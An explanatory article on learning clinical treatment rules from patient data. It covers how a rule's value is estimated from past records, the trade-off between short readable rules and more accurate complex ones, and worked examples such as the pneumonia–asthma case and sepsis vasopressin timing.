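# Clinical treatment rules with few variables: accuracy, ease of use and adoption

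## What a treatment rule is and how its value is measured

A treatment rule is a function that takes a patient's variables (age, blood pressure, laboratory results) and returns a treatment decision. It can be as simple as "Give the drug if systolic blood pressure is below 90" or as complex as a neural network that calculates a dose from several hundred entries in a hospital record. Statisticians often call it an individualized treatment regime, and researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions, call it a policy. Some rules return a probability of treating instead of a yes or no. Current practice can be described as a rule of this kind, because clinicians often treat similar patients differently, and researchers can estimate from the records how often they chose each option.

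Researchers can learn such rules from patient data, but they disagree about how complicated the rules should be. Some want only a few variables, so that clinicians can check the rules and will use them. Others accept a complex rule if patients do better under it. Both positions depend on what "better" means and how to measure it.

### Risk scores and treatment rules

A risk score is a formula that estimates the chance of an outcome, such as death within thirty days. Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2022) observe in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems* that hospitals commonly use risk scores but rarely use learned treatment rules. The two are easy to confuse because a risk score becomes a treatment rule once someone adds a threshold for action, such as treating everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 10%.

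Researchers usually judge a risk score by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients by risk. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The C-index extends this to time-to-event outcomes by measuring the probability that, of two patients, the one who has the event sooner has the higher score.

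Neither number measures what happens when clinicians act on the score. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model is accurate. A clinician might therefore withhold palliative radiotherapy from them because they seem unlikely to live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so these patients would have benefited most.

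Risk and benefit are different quantities. According to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, scores that ignore treatment assume that benefit rises or falls steadily with risk. The paper gives the example of ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. ECMO may be futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who has a high risk of death and cannot have a transplant, while a patient with a new heart and the same risk may benefit greatly.

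### Value, and an invented example

The value of a treatment rule is the average outcome patients would have if clinicians treated everyone according to it. In symbols, V(d) = E[Y(d(X))], where X is the patient's variables, d(X) is the rule's decision and Y(a) is the outcome the patient would have under treatment a. The best possible rule recommends treatment exactly when the patient's expected outcome is better with treatment than without it.

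In an invented example, two yes/no variables, A and B, divide 1,000 patients into four equal groups.

| Group (250 patients each) | Deaths without treatment | Effect of treatment on survival |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10% | +8 points |
| A only | 15% | +4 points |
| B only | 30% | +1 point |
| Neither | 40% | −5 points |

The best rule that uses both variables treats everyone except the last group. Compared with treating nobody, it saves on average 20 lives in the first group, 10 in the second and 2.5 in the third, for a total of 32.5. A rule that uses only A does not save the 2.5 lives in the third group.

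| Rule | Lives saved | Patients treated as under the best rule | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if A or B | 32.5 | 100% | none |
| Treat if A | 30 | 75% | 8% |
| Treat if B | 22.5 | 75% | 31% |
| Treat everyone | 20 | 75% | 38% |

The last three rules have the same share of correct decisions, since each gets a quarter wrong, yet one loses 2.5 lives and another loses 12.5. The difference depends on which patients they get wrong. The A-only rule makes mistakes on people for whom treatment hardly matters, while treating everyone makes mistakes on people whom treatment harms.

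Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating optimal interpretable individualized treatment regimes from a classification perspective*, build their method on the fact that finding the best rule is a classification problem in which each mistake counts in proportion to the size of the treatment effect for that patient. Simulation studies can report both a rule's share of correct decisions and its value, and *Dimension-reduced outcome-weighted learning for estimating individualized treatment regimes in observational studies* (2026) has a separate formula for each. With real patients, nobody knows the best rule, so researchers can't calculate the share of correct decisions and can only try to estimate the value.

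The same invented patients show how an accurate risk score can do harm. Suppose the hospital currently treats none of them, then adopts a score that gives each group's exact risk of death. The score's AUC is 0.68, and no score built on A and B could have a higher one. Clinicians then treat everyone with a risk above 25%, which means the bottom two groups in the first table. Ten more people die than before, and because the extra deaths are among patients the score already ranked as high-risk, the AUC rises to 0.70. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can happen under quite ordinary conditions, in a simplified setting with one yes/no variable and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. It also shows that, in this setting, a score whose predicted probabilities match the observed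 ones both before and after its introduction has not changed outcomes, and so was no use for deciding treatment.

### Estimating value from past records

The direct way to measure a rule's value is to follow it and see how patients fare. For an untested rule that is often unethical, so researchers turn to the records of patients whom clinicians treated in the ordinary way, a procedure they call off-policy evaluation. The records contain each patient's outcome under the treatment that patient received and never the outcome under the alternative. The standard remedy is to reweight the patients until they resemble a population treated under the new rule:

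$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}\; y_i$$

Here s is a patient's variables, a is the treatment the patient received, and y is the outcome. The numerator, π(a|s), is the probability that the new rule would give that treatment to a patient with those variables. The denominator, π_b(a|s), is the probability that such a patient would get it under current practice. Researchers usually have to estimate this second probability from the same records.

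Suppose clinicians treated 50 of the 250 patients, or one in five, in the invented group with both A and B. Of the treated patients, 49 survived, and of the 200 untreated, 180 did. The new rule would treat all 250, so each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each untreated patient gets 0/0.8 = 0. The weighted count of survivors is 49 × 5 = 245 out of 250, or 98%, which matches the group's 90% survival without treatment plus the 8-point gain from treatment. For a rule that treated a random half of the group, the weights would be 2.5 and 0.625 and the estimate 94%, halfway between the two survival rates. The method works because the kinds of patient and their responses to treatment are the same under both rules, and the ratio corrects for the difference in how often each treatment is given.

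Many studies use weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients and gives a steadier estimate. Others fit a model that predicts each patient's outcome under each treatment. Zhang and colleagues combine weights with an outcome model, and their estimate is correct, given enough data, if either the weights or the model is right.

With any estimator, researchers have to estimate a rule's value on patients they did not use to learn it. The online tutorial *Policy Learning I* explains that a rule fits chance patterns in the data it was learned from, so its estimated value on those data is too high.

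### What the estimate assumes

Reweighting works only if every treatment the new rule might choose had a real chance of being given to every kind of patient, a condition statisticians call positivity. Estimates become unstable even when that chance is small but not zero. If clinicians had treated only 2 of the 250 patients in the example, each of the two would have a weight of 125, and the estimated survival would be 100% if both lived and 50% if one died. *Adaptive Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Mean Potential Outcome* (2026) traces unstable estimates to this practical failure of positivity.

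The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients who contribute real information to a weighted estimate of a rule's value. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it shrinks as the rule departs from what clinicians did. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied learned rules for anti-clotting drugs in a Korean stroke registry. Weighting left an effective sample of 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94 people, and Rhee abandoned the method for a model-based one. An intensive-care analysis cited in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) had an effective sample of 3.33 admissions out of 2,531. The rules for low blood pressure in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* avoided this problem,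 keeping effective samples above half the data, because they make recommendations only where clinicians had chosen several different treatments for similar patients. They therefore offer no guidance for other patients.

The other major assumption is that no unmeasured factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave a drug to patients who looked stronger, and the records do not show who looked stronger, the drug will seem more effective than it is, however many records researchers collect. A randomised trial avoids this problem because treatment is assigned by chance. Researchers can then estimate a rule's value by averaging the outcomes of patients whose assigned treatment matched the rule. But single trials are generally too small to support rules built on many characteristics, so researchers often rely on routine records.

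Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used records from 3,608 Californian patients with septic shock to learn a rule for when to add vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, to norepinephrine, the standard drug. They then tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Clinicians had started vasopressin in 31% of these patients, while 87% would have received it under the rule. They estimated by weighted importance sampling that the rule scored 31 points higher than current practice (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The odds of death were 19% lower where care matched the rule.

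The 31 points are units on a reward scale that the researchers designed, not a count of lives. The scale subtracts 20 points for a death and gives smaller credits for improvements such as a lower norepinephrine dose. In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses this study as its example, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) warn that the small credits can add up hour by hour until they outweigh the penalty for dying. A higher value on this scale therefore may not mean fewer deaths.

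Murray and colleagues also list what the data lacked, including which antibiotics patients received and whether doctors had brought the source of infection under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46, which is how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away the result. A factor as important as the right antibiotic could plausibly have links that strong. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs, which did not test this timing rule, found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval that includes no effect. Kalimouttou and colleagues ask for randomised trials before the rule is used at the bedside, and the evidence does not justify using it sooner.

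A high E-value does not establish that a rule's advantage is real either. In one of Rhee's analyses, the learned rule beat physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), with an E-value of 18.37. But the outcome was disability three months after the stroke, which depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. When Rhee subtracted the part of the outcome already predicted by patients' condition on arrival, the advantage fell to 0.0025, indistinguishable from zero. Severity was in the records, but it affected the result through the outcome measure, which the E-value does not assess. Rhee presents the subtraction as a stress test rather than an estimate of what the drugs achieve, which seems right, since it may also remove some real benefit.

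### Few variables, readable form and explanation afterwards

Value measures what a rule does for patients, not whether a person can understand it. The word "interpretable" covers several properties that need not occur together. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the structure of a rule from the number of variables in it. A sparse rule uses few of the available variables, but a neural network that uses only three measurements is sparse and still opaque. Anyone can read a points system with twenty-two items, but few people could apply it from memory.

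When a treatment rule is easy to read, people can spot its mistakes. The tutorial *Policy Learning I* simulates 1,000 people with four variables. Only the second variable changes the effect of treatment, and people above 0.5 on it benefit. The learned rule is a small decision tree that first splits people on the fourth variable, then treats those above 0.51 on the second variable in one branch and those above 0.46 in the other. A reader can see that the first split barely changes who is treated and could be removed.

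A post-hoc explanation is a simplified account, produced afterwards, of why a complex model gave a certain output. Kalimouttou and colleagues used SHAP, a common technique that assigns each variable a number for its influence on the model's decision. The four most influential were time since the onset of shock, a score for organ failure, the norepinephrine dose and blood lactate. These four do not make up a treatment rule, because the model used 14 measurements updated every hour as well as the patient's characteristics at the outset. A doctor who knew only the four could not work out what it would recommend.

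Building a treatment rule with few variables can still require data on many, because to estimate who benefits, researchers must adjust for everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. In a study of 2,190 migraine patients, Zhang and colleagues left ethnicity and type of clinic out of their rule on ethical grounds but still used both to estimate the treatment effects on which they based it.

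## The case for rules with few variables

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the fullest case for leaving most of the variables researchers collect out of a treatment rule. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models they can read, and that explaining an opaque model afterwards is a poor substitute. She and Berk Ustun worked on points systems that a doctor can add up by hand, and in 2017 she and Himabindu Lakkaraju published a method for learning if-then treatment rules. Most of her evidence concerns models that predict an outcome, often in criminal justice, but the reasoning applies to treatment rules too.

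### What a short rule makes easier

A clinician can work through a short rule with the patient's chart open and compare the result with their own judgement. Rudin cites two psychology papers for the claim that people can handle at most seven items at once, give or take two, though the title of one gives the number as four. A reader can see how a handful of variables act together but can at best look at fifty one at a time.

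Users can also see more easily what a short rule leaves out. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 inputs but omits the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin suspects many judges do not know this. With a short, public formula, a judge could see the gap and allow for it. Similarly, a doctor who can see that a dosing rule leaves out kidney function can depart from it for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

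Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, against 5% of forms with five. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes changed bail decisions. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of short forms, since one wrong entry among 130 usually changes the total score less than one among five.

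Another hospital may not measure every input a rule needs, or may record some of them differently. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest x-rays that relied partly on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of x-ray machine, not the state of the lungs. Such a model can lose much of its accuracy when a hospital buys new equipment. A rule with only three inputs is less likely to have these problems, but a hospital that lacks one of the three measurements cannot use it.

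Short rules are easier to estimate from limited data. Two yes/no variables can divide 1,000 patients into four groups of 250, enough to compare treated and untreated patients in each. Eight yes/no variables divide them into 256 groups of about four. In groups that small, chance largely determines whether the treated patients did better, and a rule based on those differences will do worse on new patients than on the patients used to create it. Methods for learning long rules have a milder form of this problem because they do not estimate every group separately.

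Rudin argues against keeping a complex model and adding a post-hoc explanation. In Rudin's view, an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong for some patients. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a doctor cannot tell whether the patient at hand belongs to the other 10%. Rudin suggests that lawmakers consider forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The effect of such a law would depend on how often readable models perform equally well.

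### Many models that are nearly as good

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Researchers now call all the models whose performance is within a chosen margin of the best the Rashomon set. Breiman also believed that simple models generally had to be less accurate. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the conflict between accuracy and simplicity mostly disappears where the Rashomon effect is strong.

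Two patients with identical charts can have different outcomes, so even the best possible model makes many mistakes. When outcomes are this unpredictable, complicated models tend to fit chance patterns and do worse on new patients, so researchers move towards simpler kinds of model. Among these, a larger share of models perform about equally well.

Any good complicated function has many others close to it that give almost the same predictions, and some of these are usually simpler, just as a curve with many bends often has a smoother curve running beside it. If the set of good models is large enough to include all the models close to some complicated one, it includes the simpler ones too.

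The argument therefore depends on noisy outcomes and on a family of simple models flexible enough to come close to the complicated ones. Rudin accepts that it may fail when there is no noise, as when a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Huge neural networks are far ahead of simple models on images and language.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, had reported the same thing in a reply to Breiman. All of Hoadley's models with 27 to 36 variables did equally well on test data, and a points-based scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin found something similar when predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City. Different algorithms trained on the same data differed in performance by at most 1%. But reading the models exposed faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

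Neither example comes from medicine, and a scorecard with 27 variables is not short. Rudin counts as simple any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including models made of one curve per variable. The argument supports readable models more directly than it supports rules with three or four variables.

Two treatment rules can also have nearly the same value while disagreeing about many patients, as "Treat if A" and the best rule do in the four-group example. *Policy Learning I* uses simulated data to compare a small tree with a flexible rule that could draw on curves for all four variables. On 500 people held back for testing, the flexible rule had an estimated value of 0.156 and the tree 0.157, each with a standard error of 0.013. Only one variable affected who benefited, so a small tree was likely to do well.

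Computer programs can now list the models that perform almost as well as the best one. There are many candidates to search. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, quote an estimate that 20 yes/no variables allow 8.4 × 10^18 decision trees with four levels of questions. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a program that lists the near-best trees when every variable is yes/no. Heile and colleagues extend the search to measurements such as age and consider every possible cut-off. They found that a search limited to a few cut-offs can miss important variables. Both programs list trees that classify people, not treatment rules.

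Under these conditions, there is likely to be a simple model that performs almost as well as the best one, but only measurement on a given set of patients can show whether there is.

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset. Logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted variables, reached 0.77. The team still judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

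A third, less accurate method produced readable if-then rules, and one of them alarmed the team. It predicted that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but those the team asked thought the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. This care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

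The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern from the same data. The team knew several ways to correct this error, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but abandoned the networks because they could not tell what other errors remained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables. They fitted a generalized additive model, which gives each variable its own curve and adds the heights of the curves to get a patient's risk, with joint graphs for ten pairs of variables. On patients held back for testing, this model had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. The asthma pattern was easy to see in the model,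 and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients.

Because each variable has its own term, the researchers could delete the asthma curve or redraw it by hand. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for such editing and uses the deletion as an example. With the curve deleted, the model gives a patient with asthma the same risk as a similar patient without it, which may still be too low. Researchers would need records of asthmatic patients who were sent home to learn how dangerous asthma is for pneumonia patients treated there, but hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma.

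Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on the model's purpose. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths and setting money aside should keep the asthma effect, because under current care patients with asthma do die less often.

By looking at the heart rate curve, Caruana and colleagues also found a quirk in the records. Heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, meaning staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A hospital that enters everyone's true heart rate would therefore give the model values absent from its training data.

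The pneumonia case is strong evidence for readable models but much weaker evidence for short ones, because the model that exposed these problems had 56 terms.

### How researchers learn short rules

Most of the methods weigh performance against size. For a treatment rule d, researchers look for the one that maximizes

$$\hat V(d) - \lambda \cdot \text{size}(d)$$

Here V̂(d) is the estimated value of rule d, and the rule's size is the number of variables, questions or if-then lines it contains. λ is how much value the researchers will give up to make the rule one unit smaller. Methods differ in the form of the rule, how they measure size and how they search for a rule.

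One approach starts from a formula with a weight for every variable and charges for the size of the weights. In the four-group example, let a be +1 for patients with A and −1 for the others, and let b do the same for B. Then this formula gives the exact effect of treatment in each group, in percentage points of survival:

$$\text{effect} = 2 + 4a + 2.5b - 0.5ab$$

For a patient with both variables, the sum is 2 + 4 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 8. A method called the lasso chooses the weights on a, b and ab to minimize half the average squared error plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In this example, it moves every weight towards zero by λ and sets any weight with an absolute value below λ to exactly zero. Moving the weight on ab slightly from zero towards −0.5 reduces the error term at a rate of 0.5 and increases the penalty at a rate of λ, so the weight stays at zero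 if λ is above 0.5.

With λ = 1 the formula becomes 2 + 3a + 1.5b, which drops the joint term but still gives the effect the right sign in all four groups. With λ = 2.5 only A is left, giving 2 + 1.5a. The shrunken weight makes the estimated effect +0.5 for patients without A, so clinicians who followed the formula would treat everyone and save 20 lives. If the researchers re-estimate the weight of A without the penalty, they get 2 + 4a, which leads to "Treat if A" and saves 30. For this reason, researchers often use the lasso to choose variables and then re-estimate the weights without the penalty.

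*Policy Learning I* uses the lasso to fit a formula that predicts outcomes with and without treatment. The resulting rule treats people who are predicted to do better with treatment. The lasso can keep variables that this decision does not need. In the tutorial's simulation, the first variable raises the outcome equally for treated and untreated people, so it helps predict the outcome but does not help decide whom to treat.

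A decision list is a series of if-then statements read from the top until one applies. Letham, Rudin and colleagues built one for stroke risk in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015). In the copy in *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), one line gives patients with a cerebrovascular disorder a risk of 47.8%, and the last line gives everyone else 8.7%. A later program, CORELS, finds the list with the best balance of errors and length, using mathematical limits to rule out most lists without testing them. On records from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to produce a three-line list that predicts re-arrest from age, sex and earlier offences. Rudin reports that the list's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

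If-then rules can also assign treatments directly. Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, learned such rules from ACTG 175, a trial of HIV drugs. A patient who meets any one of several sets of conditions, such as a certain age range together with a certain weight range, gets one treatment, and everyone else gets the other. The researchers proved that with enough data and enough sets of conditions, a rule of this form can come arbitrarily close to the best possible rule. The proof does not guarantee this for a rule with only three or four sets.

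A policy tree is a decision tree that assigns a treatment at the end of each branch. CART, a tree-building method from 1984, chooses the best first question, then the best next question, without revising earlier choices. This can fail badly. Suppose a drug helps people who have exactly one of two traits and does equal harm to people who have both or neither, and the four groups are the same size. Neither trait alone predicts whether the drug will help, so a method that chooses one question at a time finds no useful first split.

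An exhaustive search tries every first question and works out the best continuation for each. Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees*, write it as a recursion:

$$R(d, N) = \max_{s}\,\big[\,R(d-1, N_{\text{left}}) + R(d-1, N_{\text{right}})\,\big]$$

R(d, N) is the highest total reward that a tree with d levels can achieve for a group of patients N. Each possible question s splits the group into a left and a right part. When no levels remain, everyone in the group gets the treatment with the higher total reward. With real patients, each person's reward under each treatment is an estimate that combines an outcome model with weights.

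In the four-group example the reward is the number of lives saved compared with no treatment. A search for the best tree with one question goes like this:

| Question | Treating those who answer yes | Treating those who answer no | Best choice | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A? | 20 + 10 = +30 | 2.5 − 12.5 = −10 | Treat only yes | 30 |
| B? | 20 + 2.5 = +22.5 | 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 | Treat only yes | 22.5 |

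With no questions, the best choice is to treat everyone, which saves 20. The search therefore returns "Treat if A". With two levels, it returns "Treat if A or B", checking B only in patients without A. This rule saves 32.5, the same as the best rule. Checking B first and then A gives the same total.

The number of possible trees grows so fast that a program has to skip most of them. Suppose the best tree so far saves 30 lives, and a split at age 60 saves 22. Splitting at age 61 instead moves 12 patients from one branch to the other. If the two treatments differ by at most half a life for each of these patients, the new total is at most 28, so the program can skip that split without calculating its total. Cussens and colleagues added this shortcut and others, such as storing the answers to repeated sub-problems, to an existing program. For 10,000 simulated patients with 60 yes/no variables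 and trees three levels deep, the time fell from 41 minutes to 5.5 seconds. Continuous measurements are harder because each allows a split at every observed value. With 2,000 patients, ten such measurements and three treatments, the time fell from 12 hours to 14 minutes.

In *Fast optimization of weighted sparse decision trees*, Behrouz, Lécuyer and colleagues (2022) studied tree searches that give some patients more weight than others, as a search for a treatment rule must. The largest recent searches have been for classification trees. In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) handled 786,363 records with 653 yes/no variables by searching exhaustively among 20 variables at a time and then swapping in new candidates. Each search finds the best tree for its 20 variables, but those 20 are not guaranteed to include the right ones.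 Tu and Fan's method also allows for treatment rules, but they tested it only on five classification tasks.

Clinical researchers already use policy trees. *Towards Optimal Valve Prescription for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement (TAVR) Surgery* (2025) describes one that chooses among replacement heart valves so that fewer patients need a pacemaker afterwards. The researchers first estimated each patient's outcome with each valve, then improved the tree one split at a time until no change helped. This is faster than an exhaustive search but can miss the best tree. Better optimization does not always improve results on new data. Rudin noted in 2018 that one company's optimized trees were often no better than CART's.

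Points systems are older than any of these programs. Rudin traces them to a 1928 model of parole violation, and physicians have since developed hundreds. The obvious way to make one is to fit an ordinary formula and round its weights, but rounding can throw information away. Weights of 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4 become 1, 0 and 0, and two variables that together counted for 0.8 vanish. Ustun and Rudin's program RiskSLIM searches the whole numbers directly:

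$$\min_{b_j \in \{-10,\dots,10\}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i \sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\big) + \lambda \cdot \#\{j : b_j \neq 0\}$$

The first part measures how badly the points b predict the outcome y, coded as +1 or −1, from the variables x. The second adds λ for every variable whose points are not zero. Unlike the lasso's penalty, this penalty is the same however large the points are, so it does not shrink them.

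RiskSLIM can solve the problem within minutes for any number of people and a moderate number of variables. One of its scores predicts re-arrest within three years from five yes/no items about age and past arrests, each worth plus or minus one point. A total of 0 means a risk of 27%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73%. Rudin describes a collaborator who had spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables to try to build a score by hand before RiskSLIM helped. *FasterRisk* (2022) presents a newer program for building the same kind of score.

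These scores estimate risk, so a treatment rule needs both a threshold and points that reflect benefit. In the four-group example, giving one point each for A and B and treating patients with at least one point reproduces the best rule. If the threshold is two points, clinicians treat only the patients with both variables and save 20 lives.

### Choosing the number of variables

The number λ sets how much benefit each extra variable must add to be included in a rule. In the four-group example, this benefit can be measured in lives saved per 1,000 patients. Using A saves ten more lives than treating everyone, and adding B saves another 2.5. If each variable must save fewer than 2.5 lives, the best rule uses both. If the requirement is between 2.5 and 10, the best rule is "Treat if A", and if it is above 10, the best rule is to treat everyone.

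Tschernutter and colleagues recommend that clinicians either set the penalty for each if-then condition themselves or cap the number of conditions. In the HIV data, the outcome is the rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. A penalty of 25 means accepting an average count lower by 25 cells per cubic millimetre for every condition removed. Doctors can debate a number in clinical units more easily than an abstract λ.

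Researchers can also choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the patients into several parts. For each candidate λ, they learn the rule on all but one part, test it on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has served as the test. They then keep the λ with the best average result.

In Tu and Fan's tests on five datasets, average accuracy on the records used for learning kept rising as trees grew deeper, from 80.1% with four levels to 81.0% with seven. On records held back for testing, accuracy peaked at three levels for two datasets, at four for two others and at five for the last. One of the datasets that peaked at four levels had 101,766 records of patients with diabetes.

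A tree with four levels can contain up to 15 different questions, although nobody has to answer more than four. The most accurate tree may therefore use more variables than the seven or so that Rudin thinks a person can keep in mind. If it does, the case for a shorter rule depends on what people can use, which only experiments with clinicians can determine.

### What a short list leaves out

The main objection to short rules is that a reader sees only the variables they include. The pneumonia rules of the 1990s, for example, included asthma, which looked protective in the data. The team could have corrected that error and felt safe. But chest pain and heart disease also looked protective, and none of the rules mentioned them. Caruana writes that the team recognized this only when the modern model showed a curve for every variable.

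A variable on the list can also stand in for one that is missing, as asthma did for fast and intensive care. Caruana warns that deleting such variables from the data does not solve the problem. Wheezing and chronic lung disease were also among the 46 variables, and without asthma they would probably have picked up part of the same pattern, where doctors would have been less likely to notice it. Caruana recommends keeping every variable, making the model readable and editing the parts that are wrong, which protects patients but does not produce a short rule.

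Defenders of short rules may reply that researchers can adjust for a variable without putting it in the rule, as Zhang and colleagues did in their migraine study. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are severely ill, and a drug lowers everyone's risk of death by ten percentage points, from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 20% to 10% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 400 of the 500 severe patients and 100 of the 500 mild ones. Then 170 of the treated patients die (34%) and 130 of the untreated (26%), so the drug looks harmful. Comparing patients of equal severity shows the ten-point benefit, and the best rule is to treat everyone, so the rule doesn't need to include severity.

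This reply applies only to variables that researchers have measured. Factors missing from the records, such as the intensive care in the pneumonia data, are a problem for long rules as well as short ones.

Leaving out a variable that changes who benefits from treatment makes outcomes worse on average. Researchers can estimate how much worse by comparing the values of the rules with and without that variable, but the average difference does not show which patients do worse. In the four-group example, all the extra deaths from leaving out B are among the patients with B alone.

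Clinicians can make up for some of a rule's omissions, like the judge in Rudin's example who sees that a score leaves out the seriousness of the charge. To do so, they have to notice the omission and know that it matters. Anyone can see that a three-item rule does not include pregnancy, but judging whether it should takes medical knowledge.

Lists of models that perform almost equally well provide another check, because they show which variables can replace one another. Doctors can then choose the model whose variables they trust, which Rudin considers an advantage. But models that perform equally well overall can give the same person different predictions. Heile and colleagues counted the people who received conflicting predictions from near-equal trees, and found that this count took longer to settle than the list of important variables as they refined the search. For these people, the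 choice between two rules is partly arbitrary, whether the rules are short or long.

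## The case for the most accurate rule

Opponents of short rules argue that if a complex rule saves more lives than a readable one, more patients will die in a hospital that chooses the readable rule. Some believe clinicians can use a rule they don't understand if it has been proven to benefit patients, as they do with many drugs. Others want clinicians to understand something about each recommendation, so they keep the complex rule and add an explanation.

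### Treatments without a known mechanism

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that proof that a medical tool works matters more than understanding how it works. He sees an opaque model that reliably makes good decisions as no stranger than aspirin or lithium. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although researchers are still unsure why it works.

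Doctors who trusted a theory have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because participants who took beta-carotene had more lung cancer and more deaths. London adds that clinical judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to say exactly how, and nobody has tested the adjustment.

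London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something that makes up for the lost accuracy. Developers should state which decision a system is for, test it on varied groups of patients and compare it with usual care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Hospitals should then keep checking it. On the pneumonia case, London argues that the records showed who died under usual care, so nobody should have expected them to show who could do without it.

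Other researchers have since restated and disputed this argument. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers and found no agreement on whether explanations are necessary, and no trend over time. They concluded that explanations are unnecessary as long as a clinician makes the final decision. A doctor who knows something about the patient's condition can use that knowledge to assess an opaque recommendation and give the patient reasons for the decision. A doctor who knows nothing relevant could not judge an explanation and would have to rely on the system's track record.

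Many doctors fall between these two cases. They may not know the best dose for a patient, but they would recognise a bad reason for a dose, such as a weight entered in pounds and read as kilograms.

Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that the best readable rule can equal the best rule overall but never beat it, because readable rules are a subset of all possible rules. However, when researchers learn rules from limited records, a readable rule can sometimes beat one that didn't have to be readable.

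In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues compare an opaque system to an approved drug. Many doctors know little about the trial behind a drug they prescribe, but they trust the regulator and the experts who examined it. Babic and colleagues want regulators to rely more on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and less on whether anyone can explain the system. They make an exception for systems that help allocate scarce treatments, such as dialysis machines. They think patients should be able to know the procedure in advance, even if a readable rule is less accurate.

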